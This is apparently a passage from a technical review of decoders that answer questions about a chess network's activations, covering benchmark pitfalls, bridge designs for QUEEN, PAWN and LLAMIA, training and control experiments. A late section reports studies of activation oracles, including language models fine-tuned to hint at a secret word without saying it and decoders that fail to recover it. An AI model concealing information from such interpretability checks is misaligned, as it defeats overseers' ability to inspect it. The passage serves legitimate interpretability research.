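The sample answers also show that such data would be hard to grade automatically. For what appears to be the same position, one answer gives an evaluation of +0.5 and a line starting with a move from d5 to c6, while another gives +0.4 and a line starting with a move from e4 to d6. The sample answer to the legal-move question, which is limited to ten moves, leaves out the move to c6. Labels like these may be good enough for a warm-up stage, but an exact-match test would mark some correct replies wrong.

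### Reusing a text benchmark

Some questions can come from existing benchmarks. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions for ordinary language models, which receive the position as a FEN in the prompt. To test a decoder, one could keep the questions and answers but replace the FEN with the agent's activations.

| Category | Tasks | Questions | What they ask | Use for a decoder |
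|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 11 | 1,100 | Piece placement, legal moves, checks, the board after 1 to 15 moves | Direct |
| Motifs | 6 | 600 | Pins, skewers, forks, batteries, discovered and double checks | Direct, with the benchmark's definitions |
| Short Tactics | 24 | 900 | The first move of a puzzle | Tests move choice |
| Position Judgment | 5 | 500 | Which of five engine evaluations is closest | Tests evaluation |
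| Semantic | 4 | 400 | Which of four human comments fits the move | Only partly checkable by program |

The questions must not include the FEN. GPT-5 answered 97% of the structural questions correctly in 2025 from the text alone, so a decoder that also saw the FEN could do well without using the activations. Scores with and without the FEN would not be comparable either, because reading the FEN is part of what makes the original questions hard. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score rose from 24.1% to 31.0%.

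The answer key also needs checking. ChessQA treats a piece pinned to its king as unable to capture anything, control an empty square or protect another piece. This rule is right for a pinned knight, which can never move, but a rook pinned along a file can still slide along it and may capture the piece that pins it. Anyone who reuses these three tasks should replace the rule with the library's list of legal moves, or leave out pinned pieces.

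### Answers that a decoder can guess

Some questions have the same answer almost every time. Checkmate ends the game, so at most one position per game is checkmate. If a program samples evenly from a game with 80 positions, a decoder that always replies "no" to "Is it checkmate?" is right at least 98.75% of the time. Checks are more common. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), which trains chess models on games without checks, reports that such games make up only 9.1% of its data. But if a game has four checks in 80 positions, the mover is still not in check in 95% of the positions.

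Future-position questions also have a default answer, though a less obvious one, which is whatever stands on the chosen square now. An ordinary move changes only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. With one to eight moves, all equally likely, the average number of changed squares is at most nine out of 64 (ignoring castling and en passant, which are rare). A decoder could therefore ignore the supplied moves, give the default answer and be right about 86% of the time. To test whether the decoder can follow the moves, the program has to ask often enough about squares that the moves change, and report the score on those squares separately.

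But the question can also give away part of the answer for those squares. In QUEEN's example about the fourth rank, the question includes the bishop's move to h4, so the decoder needs to find only the pawn on d4. The legal-move questions in the catalogue name the piece as well as its square, which reveals how it moves, so the code above names only the square.

A results table reveals skew if it lists each question type separately, next to the score from always giving the best single answer. Bhaskar and colleagues report one accuracy for each of their four groups, so readers can't tell how much of the dynamic score comes from easy types. Scoring 99% on checkmate questions would mean very little if always answering "no" scored 98.75%, while 90% on complete lists of captures could be impressive.

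The usual remedy is to balance the answers. For Position Judgment, Wen and colleagues took 100 positions from each of five evaluation ranges, so always giving the same answer scores 20%. Their question about checks uses only positions in which the mover is in check and asks which piece gives it. This keeps most of the answers from being "none", but the prompt has to reveal that there is a check, so the question no longer tests whether the model can notice one.

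Paired positions avoid this trade-off. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* compares two moves on two boards, where each move is legal on only one of the boards, and counts the pairs in which the model prefers the legal move both times. A model that ignores the board when ranking the moves ranks them the same way each time, so it scores zero. A question set can use the same method. The program pairs two positions for which the same question has different answers, perhaps creating the second by moving a single piece in the first, and gives credit only if the decoder gets both right.

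### Duplicates across the split

Consecutive positions in a game differ by one move, and nearly all questions about them have the same answer. If a program splits the positions at random, many test positions will have a neighbour in the training set, and a decoder can score well by memorising the neighbour's answers. Future-position questions make this worse because a training question may describe, move by move, a position in the test set. Harini and colleagues therefore split their first-stage data by game, with 4.5 million positions for training and 250,000 each for validation and testing.

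They also apply a stricter rule to LLAMIA's benchmark: no FEN from any test set may appear at any stage of training, including the base language model's supervised fine-tuning. They compared the FENs from the first-stage data and the later reinforcement learning with the test positions and found no matches. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out overlap between one commentary dataset and the pretraining data of closed models.

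A FEN rule catches repeated openings, which splitting by game does not. In one set of 1,050 games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself without an opening book, about 9% of positions overlapped between games. The program should compare only the first four fields of each FEN, because the last two are move counters and can differ when two games reach the same position by different routes. With notation relative to the mover, as in QUEEN, a position and its colour-reversed version also have the same answers, so the program should treat them as duplicates.

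Even the corrected rule allows a test position to differ from a training position by only one irrelevant pawn. To check whether such pairs matter, one can count the squares that differ between each test position and its closest match in the training set, then plot accuracy against that count. If accuracy falls as the count rises, the decoder probably relies on remembered positions. Bhaskar and colleagues remove benchmark positions from QUEEN's later training data and take at most six positions from each human game, but they describe no comparable rule for the thirteen question types.

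### Positions that people rarely reach

Human games contain strong regularities. For instance, White's king is very often on g1 after castling, and few games have three queens on the board. A decoder trained only on such games can learn what usually stands on a square and guess that when it can't read the square from the activations. These guesses will often be correct on a test set from the same games, which will raise the decoder's score.

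The fault appears when the test includes other positions. The rules library gives exact answers for any legal position, so a program can create new ones by moving a king to the centre, replacing a rook with a second queen or playing a series of random legal moves. If the score drops, though, the decoder may not be the cause. Leela learned from its own games, so its activations may also be less informative on boards that neither people nor engines would reach. Positions from engine games help to separate these explanations because they are familiar to Leela but differ from human play, so a lower score on them would suggest that the problem is in the decoder.

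### Wording that the decoder memorises

Templates produce the same few sentences millions of times. A decoder soon learns the fixed words, which make up most of each answer, so its average training loss can be low while the squares and pieces are still wrong. A program should therefore parse each answer and score its content, not how closely its wording matches the reference answer.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found signs of a related problem when they trained a text-only model to play chess. One of their datasets described Stockfish's search, using a large bank of phrases for variety. It contained no invented facts, but training on it hurt performance. They suggest that it had too few useful tokens (moves and evaluations) among "memorizable prompts". Datasets with short, direct answers mostly did better. The experiment measured chess skill, not the ability to answer questions about activations,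 so its support for short templates is only suggestive.

Using three phrasings per question type, as in QUEEN, is better than using one, but it doesn't show whether the decoder can answer a phrasing it hasn't seen. The simplest test is to leave one phrasing of each type out of training. If a decoder correctly answers "Where can the knight move?" but fails on the held-out "Which squares can the knight reach?", it has learned to rely partly on the wording of the training questions.

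### A small model that beats larger ones

A test set can be free of exact duplicates and still measure less than it seems to. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) reports results for KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters that was trained only on positions paired with their best moves and cannot answer questions in words. On 300 checkmate puzzles containing 600 positions, the best version found a correct move at the first attempt in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a model with three billion parameters trained on games and chess writing from the web, did so in 27.9%.

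KinGPT also scored 70.3% on puzzles covering twenty themes, while C1, a chess model with four billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, scored 53.6%. This comparison is less reliable because C1's test puzzles were not public, so Tang had to draw a different sample with the same themes.

Tang removed every test FEN from KinGPT's puzzle training data, so KinGPT did not simply look up the answers. But 13.3 million of its 13.4 million training positions came from the same Lichess puzzle database as the test. A version trained only on positions from Stockfish's games got 2.2% of the moves right, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang takes this as evidence that the source of the positions matters a great deal, but that version also had about 240 times fewer distinct positions to learn from, so its poor results could be due to the source of the data, its quantity, or both.

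The puzzle results alone don't establish Tang's broader conclusion that pattern-matching explains most of the impressive scores of chess language models. Leela's network also learns from positions, moves and results without any text, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead inside it. KinGPT might have learned to calculate a little as well, and Tang did not examine its activations. The results do show that a model can get a high puzzle score without being able to explain or describe anything, so a decoder's puzzle score is poor evidence that it can answer questions about a position, let alone about the agent.

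The easiest precaution when building a test set is to train a small model on the same kind of data and publish its score next to the decoder's. The test should also include positions from a source not used in the training set, with enough training data from each source for a fair comparison. It should count only the first attempt, because ChessGPT's score rose from 27.9% to 58.7% when Tang allowed it ten tries at each move.

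Prompts need the same care. Tang measured how often two general-purpose models of similar size produced a legal move, with and without a line in the prompt stating the evaluation of the position. Adding the line raised one model's rate from 5.5% to 20.0% and lowered the other's from 19.3% to 3.1%. A test using only one of these prompts could have made either model look several times better or worse than a test using the other prompt.

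## Connecting the decoder to the agent and training it

A language model takes in text, so it needs a bridge to use a chess network's activations. The bridge is a set of trained layers that converts the activations into a form the language model can process. Pan and colleagues had an easier task because their decoder was a copy of the model whose activations it decoded, with vectors of the same width. Leela and an ordinary language model have vectors of different widths and were trained on different data.

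Bhaskar and colleagues tried three ways of connecting the decoder to the agent for QUEEN, and Harini and colleagues built another for LLAMIA. All four keep the agent's weights frozen during training. A decoder meant to describe Leela needs Leela to be frozen, because training the two together would change the network under study.

### Cross-attention

QUEEN's agent is BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters. Its decoder is SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with 36 layers and little or no training on chess. The activations enter the decoder in four steps:

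1. Leela processes the position once, and the software keeps 16 arrays of activations, $E_0$ to $E_{15}$. Each is 64 × 1,024, with one row per square. Leela has only 15 layers, so $E_0$ is presumably the encoded board that enters the first layer.
2. The question passes through the decoder. If the text has $T$ tokens, each decoder layer works on an array $H$ of size $T$ × 2,048.
3. Before every second decoder layer, from layer 0 to layer 30, a new block compares the text with the squares. Block $i$ receives $E_i$ and the array $H$ that is about to enter decoder layer $2i$.
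4. The block adds its result, another $T$ × 2,048 array, to $H$, and the decoder carries on as before.

The comparison in step 3 is cross-attention. The text supplies the queries and the squares supply the keys and values:

$$\mathrm{CA}(H, E_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(HW_Q)(E_iW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) E_i W_V W_O .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and training sets the four matrices $W$. The softmax produces a $T$ × 64 table whose rows each hold one text token's weights over the 64 squares. In practice, several attention heads each compute their own table. The token for e4 in a question could therefore draw mainly on Leela's vector for e4. The decoder can use the board vectors again at every later token, including those in the answer.

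A gate controls how much of this reaches the decoder:

$$H' = H + \tanh(\alpha_i)\,\mathrm{CA}(H, E_i).$$

Since $\alpha_i$ starts at zero, $\tanh(\alpha_i)$ is also zero, and the decoder at first behaves exactly as it did without the bridge. This prevents the untrained block from adding noise to a working language model. The zero gate also blocks the error signal to the block's matrices, so within the block only the gate can change at the first step. The matrices begin to learn once the gate is no longer zero.

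The design comes from *Flamingo* (2022), a model that answers questions about images. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, Flamingo's blocks also contain a trained feed-forward layer, while the language model's own layers stay frozen. In a three-billion-parameter version, the gates grew quickly from zero at every depth. But *Flamingo* warns against concluding much from the gates' sizes, because the activations they multiply may also vary in size from layer to layer.

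Flamingo passes on only the last layer of its image network, while QUEEN uses all 16 arrays so that the decoder can also draw on the earlier stages of Leela's processing. This makes good answers easier to get but harder to interpret, because $E_0$ probably contains little more than the board itself. The bridge also has about 470 million parameters, nearly twice as many as Leela, so it is large enough to learn some chess itself.

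The notation also has to match the activations. Leela's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, as Monroe and colleagues describe, so a black king on g8 with Black to move appears in the same place as a white king on g1 with White to move. QUEEN's tokens for squares and pieces follow the same convention. If they used ordinary square names, the bridge would also have to learn when to flip the board.

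### Prefix tokens and the key-value cache

The second bridge follows LLaVA, another model for images and text. For each square, the software joins the vectors from all 16 arrays into one vector of 16,384 numbers. A two-layer network then reduces each vector to 2,048 numbers, the size of a word embedding in SmolLM3. The resulting 64 vectors go in front of the question as if they were words, and learned embeddings mark each square's file and rank. The decoder's own attention layers then process the vectors together with the question.

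This bridge is much lighter, with about 83 million trainable parameters, but it did not give meaningful results while the decoder stayed frozen. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore adapted the decoder's attention layers with LoRA, a method that keeps each weight matrix $W$ and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The correction has rank 16, so $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in $W$. But the decoder itself now learns from chess questions, so it is harder to attribute an improvement in its answers to the activations.

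The third bridge writes to the key-value cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. The bridge adds 64 entries, one per square, to the cache of every decoder layer. It has about 612 million parameters because it needs separate matrices for each of the 36 layers. Bhaskar and colleagues dropped it after early tests on static questions, in which it scored roughly 5 to 10 percentage points below the other two bridges at every learning rate and with every dataset.

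### Training in four stages

The four stages take the question groups in the order described earlier.

| Stage | New questions | Repeated from earlier stages | Maximum steps | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static current | None | 50,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Dynamic current | 10% | 60,000 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | Static future | 14% | 30,000 | 0.000075 |
| 4 | Dynamic future | 20% | 100,000 | 0.0002 |

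With the cross-attention bridge, training changes only the bridge and the embeddings of the 76 new chess tokens, whose learning rate is a tenth of the bridge's. Bhaskar and colleagues use results on a validation set to decide when to stop each stage, and they start the next stage from the previous one's best checkpoint. They call the finished question-answering model PAWN. They later train PAWN further to recommend and explain moves, and call the resulting model QUEEN.

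### Accuracy by question type

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the first two bridges using three language models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Gemma3 (4 billion).

| Bridge | Language model | Static current | Static future | Dynamic current | Dynamic future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | SmolLM3 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 98.97% | 96.07% |
| Cross-attention | Qwen3 | 99.80% | 99.87% | 98.42% | 96.83% |
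| Cross-attention | Gemma3 | 99.04% | 98.51% | 95.47% | 79.78% |
| Prefix tokens | SmolLM3 | 99.80% | 99.80% | 99.00% | 93.20% |
| Prefix tokens | Qwen3 | 99.93% | 99.89% | 97.20% | 57.20% (stopped early) |
| Prefix tokens | Gemma3 | 99.87% | 99.23% | 95.17% | 50.70% (stopped early) |

The first row is the model they kept. Its four scores are labeled as test results in one table and as validation results in another. If the scores come from the validation set used to decide when to stop training, they are probably slightly too high.

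Adding future moves doesn't change this model's error rate on static questions, but raises it from about 1% to about 4% on dynamic questions. One dynamic question is which pieces attack or defend d5 after White's pawn moves from e3 to e4. The correct answer is two attackers, including the pawn that just moved, and three defenders. To answer correctly, the model has to update the board and then work out the lines of attack in the new position.

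Leela never receives the moves in the question, and SmolLM3 is frozen and has little chess knowledge, so the bridge must have learned at least part of the calculation. The 96.07% therefore measures what the bridge, the decoder and Leela's activations can do together, rather than how much Leela represents about future positions.

Bhaskar and colleagues' table shows a large advantage for cross-attention over prefix tokens only on dynamic future questions, which is narrower than their conclusion that cross-attention clearly outperforms prefix tokens. On static questions, prefix tokens did slightly better with Qwen3 and Gemma3. Two of the three comparisons on dynamic future questions use prefix runs that stopped early, after as many steps as the cross-attention runs, so they show that prefix tokens learn more slowly, but not how well they would have done with more training. In the third comparison,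 with SmolLM3, cross-attention leads by 96.07% to 93.20%, but it uses more than five times as many trainable parameters.

The choice of language model can matter more than the bridge. With cross-attention, Gemma3 scores 16 points below SmolLM3 on dynamic future questions, although both receive the same activations and training. Qwen3 does slightly better than SmolLM3 on these questions, but Bhaskar and colleagues chose SmolLM3 because it is smaller and more accurate on the other three question groups.

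### LLAMIA's 32 tokens

LLAMIA uses a narrower connection. Its agent is BT4, and its decoder is Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The bridge, a three-layer network, takes activations from layer 14 of BT4's 15 layers and produces 32 vectors of the same size as the decoder's word embeddings:

$$z_s = B_\varphi(h_s), \qquad h_s \in \mathbb{R}^{1024}, \qquad z_s \in \mathbb{R}^{32 \times 5120}.$$

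Here $s$ is the position, $h_s$ is the activation vector, and $B_\varphi$ is the bridge, with weights $\varphi$. The 5,120 applies to the 14-billion-parameter decoder; the smaller versions use 2,560 or 4,096. The prompt has 32 consecutive placeholders, and the software replaces their embeddings with the rows of $z_s$. The decoder then processes these rows like any other token embeddings.

Layer 14 produces 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for each square, but the bridge takes only one vector of that size. Harini and colleagues do not explain how they combine the 64, which anyone rebuilding the system would need to know. Averaging is one option, but it could lose information about individual squares.

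LLAMIA handles future positions very differently from PAWN. It can play a move on an internal board and have Leela process the new position, which yields another 32 tokens. Harini and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently. In one passage, new tokens arrive after every change to the board, and in another, they arrive whenever the model requests Leela's policy. A policy request also returns a text summary of Leela's preferred moves and their values, so LLAMIA normally works from text and activations together.

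### Training LLAMIA in two stages

In the first stage, the language model stays frozen and only the bridge learns. The loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,m)}\big[\log p_\theta(m \mid z_s, q)\big].$$

Here $m$ is Leela's top move in position $s$, $q$ is the written prompt, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the language model, with frozen weights $\theta$, gives $m$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training positions. The loss for an example is 1.08 if the model gives $m$ a probability of 0.34, and 0.11 if it gives $m$ a probability of 0.9. The error signal passes back through the language model to the bridge, which learns to produce vectors that make $m$ more likely. This stage takes about 39,000 steps of 256 examples each. When Harini and colleagues skipped this stage, the second stage was unstable for its first 40%.

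The second stage trains the bridge and the language model together by reinforcement learning, using a method called DAPO. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and each attempt receives a reward $R$. Training then maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A\big)\right],$$

$$r_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, z_{<t})}, \qquad A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

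- $A$, the advantage, measures how much better an attempt did than the other attempts at the same task. The mean of the eight rewards is $\mu$, and their standard deviation is $\sigma$. If two attempts earn 1, two earn 0.5 and four earn nothing, the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3 and −0.9.
- $r_t$ compares the probability of token $y_t$ under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. Both depend on the earlier text, $y_{<t}$, and on the board tokens inserted so far, $z_{<t}$.
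- The clip and the minimum limit each update. Once a token in a good attempt has become 28% more likely, raising its probability further earns no more credit. In a bad attempt, the limit is a 20% fall.
- $N$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote. The sum leaves out the board tokens, which come from the bridge, but they affect the probabilities of the written tokens, so the bridge still learns.

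The published settings also include a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which the formula omits.

This stage uses about 850,000 examples. In 500,000 of them, the model predicts the move that a human player made. The reward is 1 if that move ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, 0.25 if it ranks third and 0 otherwise. Training collapsed with an all-or-nothing reward because, under the formula, when all eight attempts score 0, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from.

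In another 200,000 examples, LLAMIA predicts a puzzle's difficulty and popularity, as measured by Lichess's users. In the remaining 150,000, it writes annotations and commentary, which GPT-4o scores. None of these rewards directly tests whether a statement about the board is true. The second stage therefore makes LLAMIA better at tasks that interest chess players but does not train it to report the contents of Leela's activations accurately.

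### How many tokens and which layer

Harini and colleagues retrained the bridge and the language model with different numbers of board tokens. The average score across their benchmark was 45.1 with 4 tokens, 49.7 with 8, 54.9 with 16, 56.9 with 32 and 56.7 with 64. They chose 32 because 64 made the average episode 28% longer without raising the score.

The improvement may level off at 32 tokens because the bridge receives too little of the information in Leela's activations, rather than because 32 tokens can hold everything useful in them. If the bridge really starts from a single vector of 1,024 numbers, extra tokens can only rearrange what is in that vector. QUEEN's bridge receives 16 arrays of 65,536 numbers each, about a thousand times as many. A version of LLAMIA that received all 64 square vectors might keep improving beyond 32 tokens.

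To choose the layer, Harini and colleagues ran the first training stage on every layer of BT4 and compared the losses on held-out positions. Layer 14 had the lowest. They then trained simple probes on each layer for four other purposes. Six of the 15 layers give a fair picture:

| Layer | Move a human played | Best move two half-moves ahead | Puzzle difficulty (rank correlation) | Tactical motif present |
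|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 28% | 0.06 | 58% |
| 8 | 11% | 66% | 0.11 | 67% |
| 12 | 14% | 92% | 0.14 | 72% |
| 14 | 14% | 89% | 0.15 | 71% |
| 15 | 13% | 82% | 0.13 | 66% |

Layers 12 to 14 are about equally good, and the last layer is a little worse on every measure. The first training stage rewards predicting Leela's own move, which favours layers where that move is easy to extract, but layer 12 looks at least as promising for questions about what comes later.

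### Stronger agents

Harini and colleagues also replaced BT4 with weaker Leela networks and retrained the bridge for each one. The ratings below are for play without search.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T72 | Convolutional | 40 million | 2,010 | 38.7 |
| T80 | Transformer | 109 million | 2,250 | 46.3 |
| T82 | Transformer | 109 million | 2,292 | 48.9 |
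| BT3 | Transformer | 160 million | 2,510 | 51.7 |
| BT4 | Transformer | 240 million | 2,810 | 56.9 |

Stronger networks gave better results every time, but most of them are also larger, and the weakest has a different architecture. T80 and T82 give the cleanest comparison because they have the same listed architecture and size. T82 is rated 42 points higher, and LLAMIA scored 2.6 points more with it. This suggests that playing strength matters apart from size and architecture, though it is only one pair of networks.

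A larger decoder helps more with some agents than with others. On predicting how interesting people find a puzzle, the 4-billion-parameter LLAMIA scored 40 with T78, the strongest convolutional network, and 41 with T80, a transformer. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 46 with T78 and 55 with T80. The larger decoder may be able to use information in the transformer's activations that the smaller one misses. Harini and colleagues caution that the bridge may suit transformers better, and that the transformers in their set are larger than the convolutional networks.

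The scores in these ablations are best compared with one another, because they differ from the main results. LLAMIA's accuracy at predicting human moves is 56% in the ablations, but 53% on one test set and 49% on the other in the paper's summary of its main results.

### A trial on Go

Harini and colleagues connected Qwen3 to KataGo to test whether the method works outside chess. They took the activations just before KataGo's output layers, where each of the board's 361 points has a vector of 384 numbers. They changed the bridge's input width to match and kept the two training stages.

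LLAMIA was trained on 8,000 positions to predict the moves of human players at two levels, 5 kyu (intermediate amateur) and 5 dan (strong amateur). The largest version predicted 48% of the 5 kyu moves and 50% of the 5 dan moves. A KataGo network built to imitate players of a given rank scored 46% and 50%, and a version of LLAMIA that received KataGo's preferred moves only as text scored 36% and 39%.

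The bridge can evidently carry useful information from a very different network. But the model only had to name moves, so the trial does not show that it can answer questions in words about KataGo's activations. Go has plenty of questions with exact answers that could test this, such as how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones has.

### Choosing between the two designs

| | PAWN | LLAMIA |
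|---|---|---|
| Parts that learn | Bridge and 76 token embeddings | Bridge, then bridge and language model |
| Activations used | All 16 arrays | Layer 14 |
| Tokens added to the prompt | None | 32 for each board state |
| Training | Up to 61 million questions | Two passes over about 5 million positions, then 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning |

PAWN's training is the better example to follow if the only goal is to read activations. Its questions have exact answers, and its language model stays frozen, so training can add chess knowledge only to the bridge and the new embeddings. LLAMIA's second stage makes sense when the goal is a useful chess assistant, because a frozen language model would not learn to write better commentary.

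Reading a single layer, as LLAMIA does, helps locate the information behind an answer. If a decoder reads only layer 12 and answers correctly, the information must have been available there, either explicitly or in a form from which the bridge could compute it. With all 16 arrays, the answer could have come from any of them. A reasonable compromise is to train on all the layers first, to find out which questions the decoder can answer, and then to train smaller bridges on single layers for the most important questions.

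The amounts of training compute are hard to compare. Harini and colleagues report 22.6 GPU-hours on A100 processors for their largest model, which seems too low. If each of the 128 examples in a batch received eight attempts, the second stage alone would have produced about three million attempts, or 38 for every second of GPU time. The figure may be hours on their whole cluster of 32 processors, or about 720 GPU-hours. The bridge is also larger than the phrase "three-layer network" suggests. Its last layer outputs 163,840 numbers, which takes 168 million weights if the layer before it has a width of 1,024.

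Running LLAMIA takes fairly little compute. The largest version calls Leela 1.9 times per query on average and answers in 1.4 seconds. PAWN doesn't lengthen the prompt, but its 16 extra blocks must run for every token it generates.

An undertrained bridge can be hard to spot because the language model still writes fluent, confident sentences. If the gates have barely moved from zero, the decoder is almost the original language model, and its answers will hardly change from one board to another. A bridge with more training may look finished on easy questions. Qwen3 with prefix tokens scored 99.93% on static current questions and 97.20% on dynamic current ones, but only 57.20% on dynamic future ones when its run stopped. Averaging the four groups would have given 88.6% and hidden the low score on dynamic future questions.

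A low score on one type of question can also mean that the agent's activations lack the information. The quickest way to check is to see whether accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Another is to try a different language model on the same activations. On dynamic future questions, Gemma3 scored 79.78% and SmolLM3 scored 96.07% with the same bridge design, so Gemma3's score was not the limit of what Leela's activations can support.

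## Testing whether the decoder reads the activations

PAWN's high scores on legal moves and checks would show little about Leela if the decoder only recovered the board from the activations and applied the rules itself. To find out how much of an answer comes from Leela, researchers need controls, which are versions of the experiment with one part removed or replaced.

### Recovering the board

Leela receives the board as input and probably passes it straight to PAWN's bridge in the first of the 16 arrays. PAWN's near-perfect score on static questions shows that the bridge works, but these questions mostly test copying. PAWN would probably score well even on a network with random weights, because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so the original encoding fades slowly.

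Copying the board from the activations isn't enough to answer dynamic questions, but the bridge is large enough to learn the rules of chess, so it could work out some answers from the board. Recovering the board helps least with questions about how Leela evaluates a position, such as which move it ranks highest. To answer those reliably, a decoder with only the board would have to choose moves much as Leela does.

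### Agents that never see the board

Static questions are a much better test when the agent receives only a list of moves and has to work out the board. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a language model with 25 million parameters that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue records of Othello games. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the record doesn't directly show who owns a square. Small classifiers could still recover the board from the model's activations. The first successful ones were nonlinear, but Neel Nanda later found that linear ones work if they label discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

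In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Adam Karvonen repeats the Othello-GPT experiment with chess. Othello-GPT's results had been poor when it was trained on human games, perhaps because there were only 130,000 of them, compared with 20 million computer-generated ones. Karvonen trained a model with 50 million parameters on five million chess games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model never received a board or the rules, but a linear probe on its activations correctly identified the contents of 99.2% of squares. A commenter noted that many boards could still be wrong. If errors were independent, all 64 squares would be right in about 60% of positions.

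A high probe score should also be compared with a baseline. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a similar model on 94 million games. Their best probes got 95% of squares right, but a probe on the input embeddings, which no layer had yet processed, got 78% because many squares are empty or hold their usual piece. The model's computation accounts for the other 17 points.

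Davis and colleagues then checked whether the model uses the information the probe finds. After White's pawn moved to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gave the capture on d5 a probability of 75.8%. They used directions taken from the probe to edit the activations as if Black's pawn had moved to e5 instead. The model then gave the capture almost no probability and gave a move by White's d-pawn 76%. High probe accuracy would not have shown that the model uses this information, and the layers with the best probes were not the best ones to edit.

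Training a decoder on an agent like Chess-GPT could therefore make static questions a meaningful test. But a decoder that receives the activations for every move might recover the moves and replay the game on its own. Supplying only the activations from a single late token would make this harder.

### Text inversion

Decoders for language models have the same problem, which researchers call text inversion. The decoder reconstructs the words near the activations and answers from those words, as anyone who had read the text could. Karvonen and colleagues' decoders are especially prone to this because roughly 600,000 of their million training examples train them to recover nearby text.

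Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested those decoders ("oracles") on tasks where nearby words don't help. In one, a language model worked on problems that either contained all the necessary information or lacked some of it. A complete problem might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version only its area. The researchers took 54 neutral passages from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same words into its work on the incomplete version. The decoder had to tell from each passage's activations whether the model was missing information. For 53 of the 54 passages, it gave the same answer for both versions of the problem. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

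In another test, the decoder had to name the number the model was about to produce. It answered "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8,369 and 138. Jakkli and colleagues also changed the reason a model doubted its work, but kept the words the same at the point where the activations were read. The decoder gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

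A decoder can also answer without using the activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, the decoder answered at least as well without activations as with them, because it was a fine-tuned Chinese model and had already learned the facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference abstract with many of the same experiments, recommends running the decoder without activations as a standard check.

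Bauer and colleagues argue that the poor record comes partly from how researchers score yes-or-no questions. Their decoders tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for answers that give in to a user's opinion, the original decoder was 50% accurate, but when they ranked cases by how strongly it leaned towards "yes", a true case outranked a false one 83% of the time. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues ranked cases the same way on their own version of the task and got only about 55%. But the bias matters for chess questions such as "Is the king in check?", where it could hide real information.

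To discourage text inversion in training, Bauer and colleagues have a language model split a passage of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues found evidence that decoders can go beyond the text, recovering facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appear nowhere in its input. For a chess decoder, the equivalent would be a fact about Leela that can't be worked out from the board.

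### Decoders that learn not to answer

The opposite error is to conclude from a wrong answer that the activations lack the information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) showed how a decoder's own training can cause wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of a language model to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained decoders on these copies' activations, expecting that a decoder trained on the "leaf" model might become especially good at finding "leaf".

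Decoders were worse at naming the secret word when they were trained on a model that had a secret word itself. In the clearest case, a decoder trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for decoders trained on a model with a different secret word and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same one. The fault depends on the word rather than the model. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" decoder gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" decoder did the reverse.

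A linear probe on the decoder's own activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 of the decoder restored much of the missing probability. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact mechanism, but the decoder may learn to filter out a word that is present throughout training because it never helps to distinguish one example from another. If so, a decoder trained on a single chess network could miss whatever is constant in that network, such as a general preference for attacking play. However, the experiment covers only five words and one base model, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse outright when asked for the word.

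### What each control rules out

Six controls bear on these problems. The last two columns show which of them the QUEEN and LLAMIA papers report.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | QUEEN | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board given as text | The position alone is enough | Yes | Yes |
| A different board encoder | Any numerical encoding of the board would do | No | Yes |
| An untrained agent | The agent passes the board along, and its training adds nothing | No | No |
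| Shuffled tokens | Extra tokens help whatever they contain | No | In part |
| Activations from another position | The decoder guesses from the question and from what is usual in chess | No | No |
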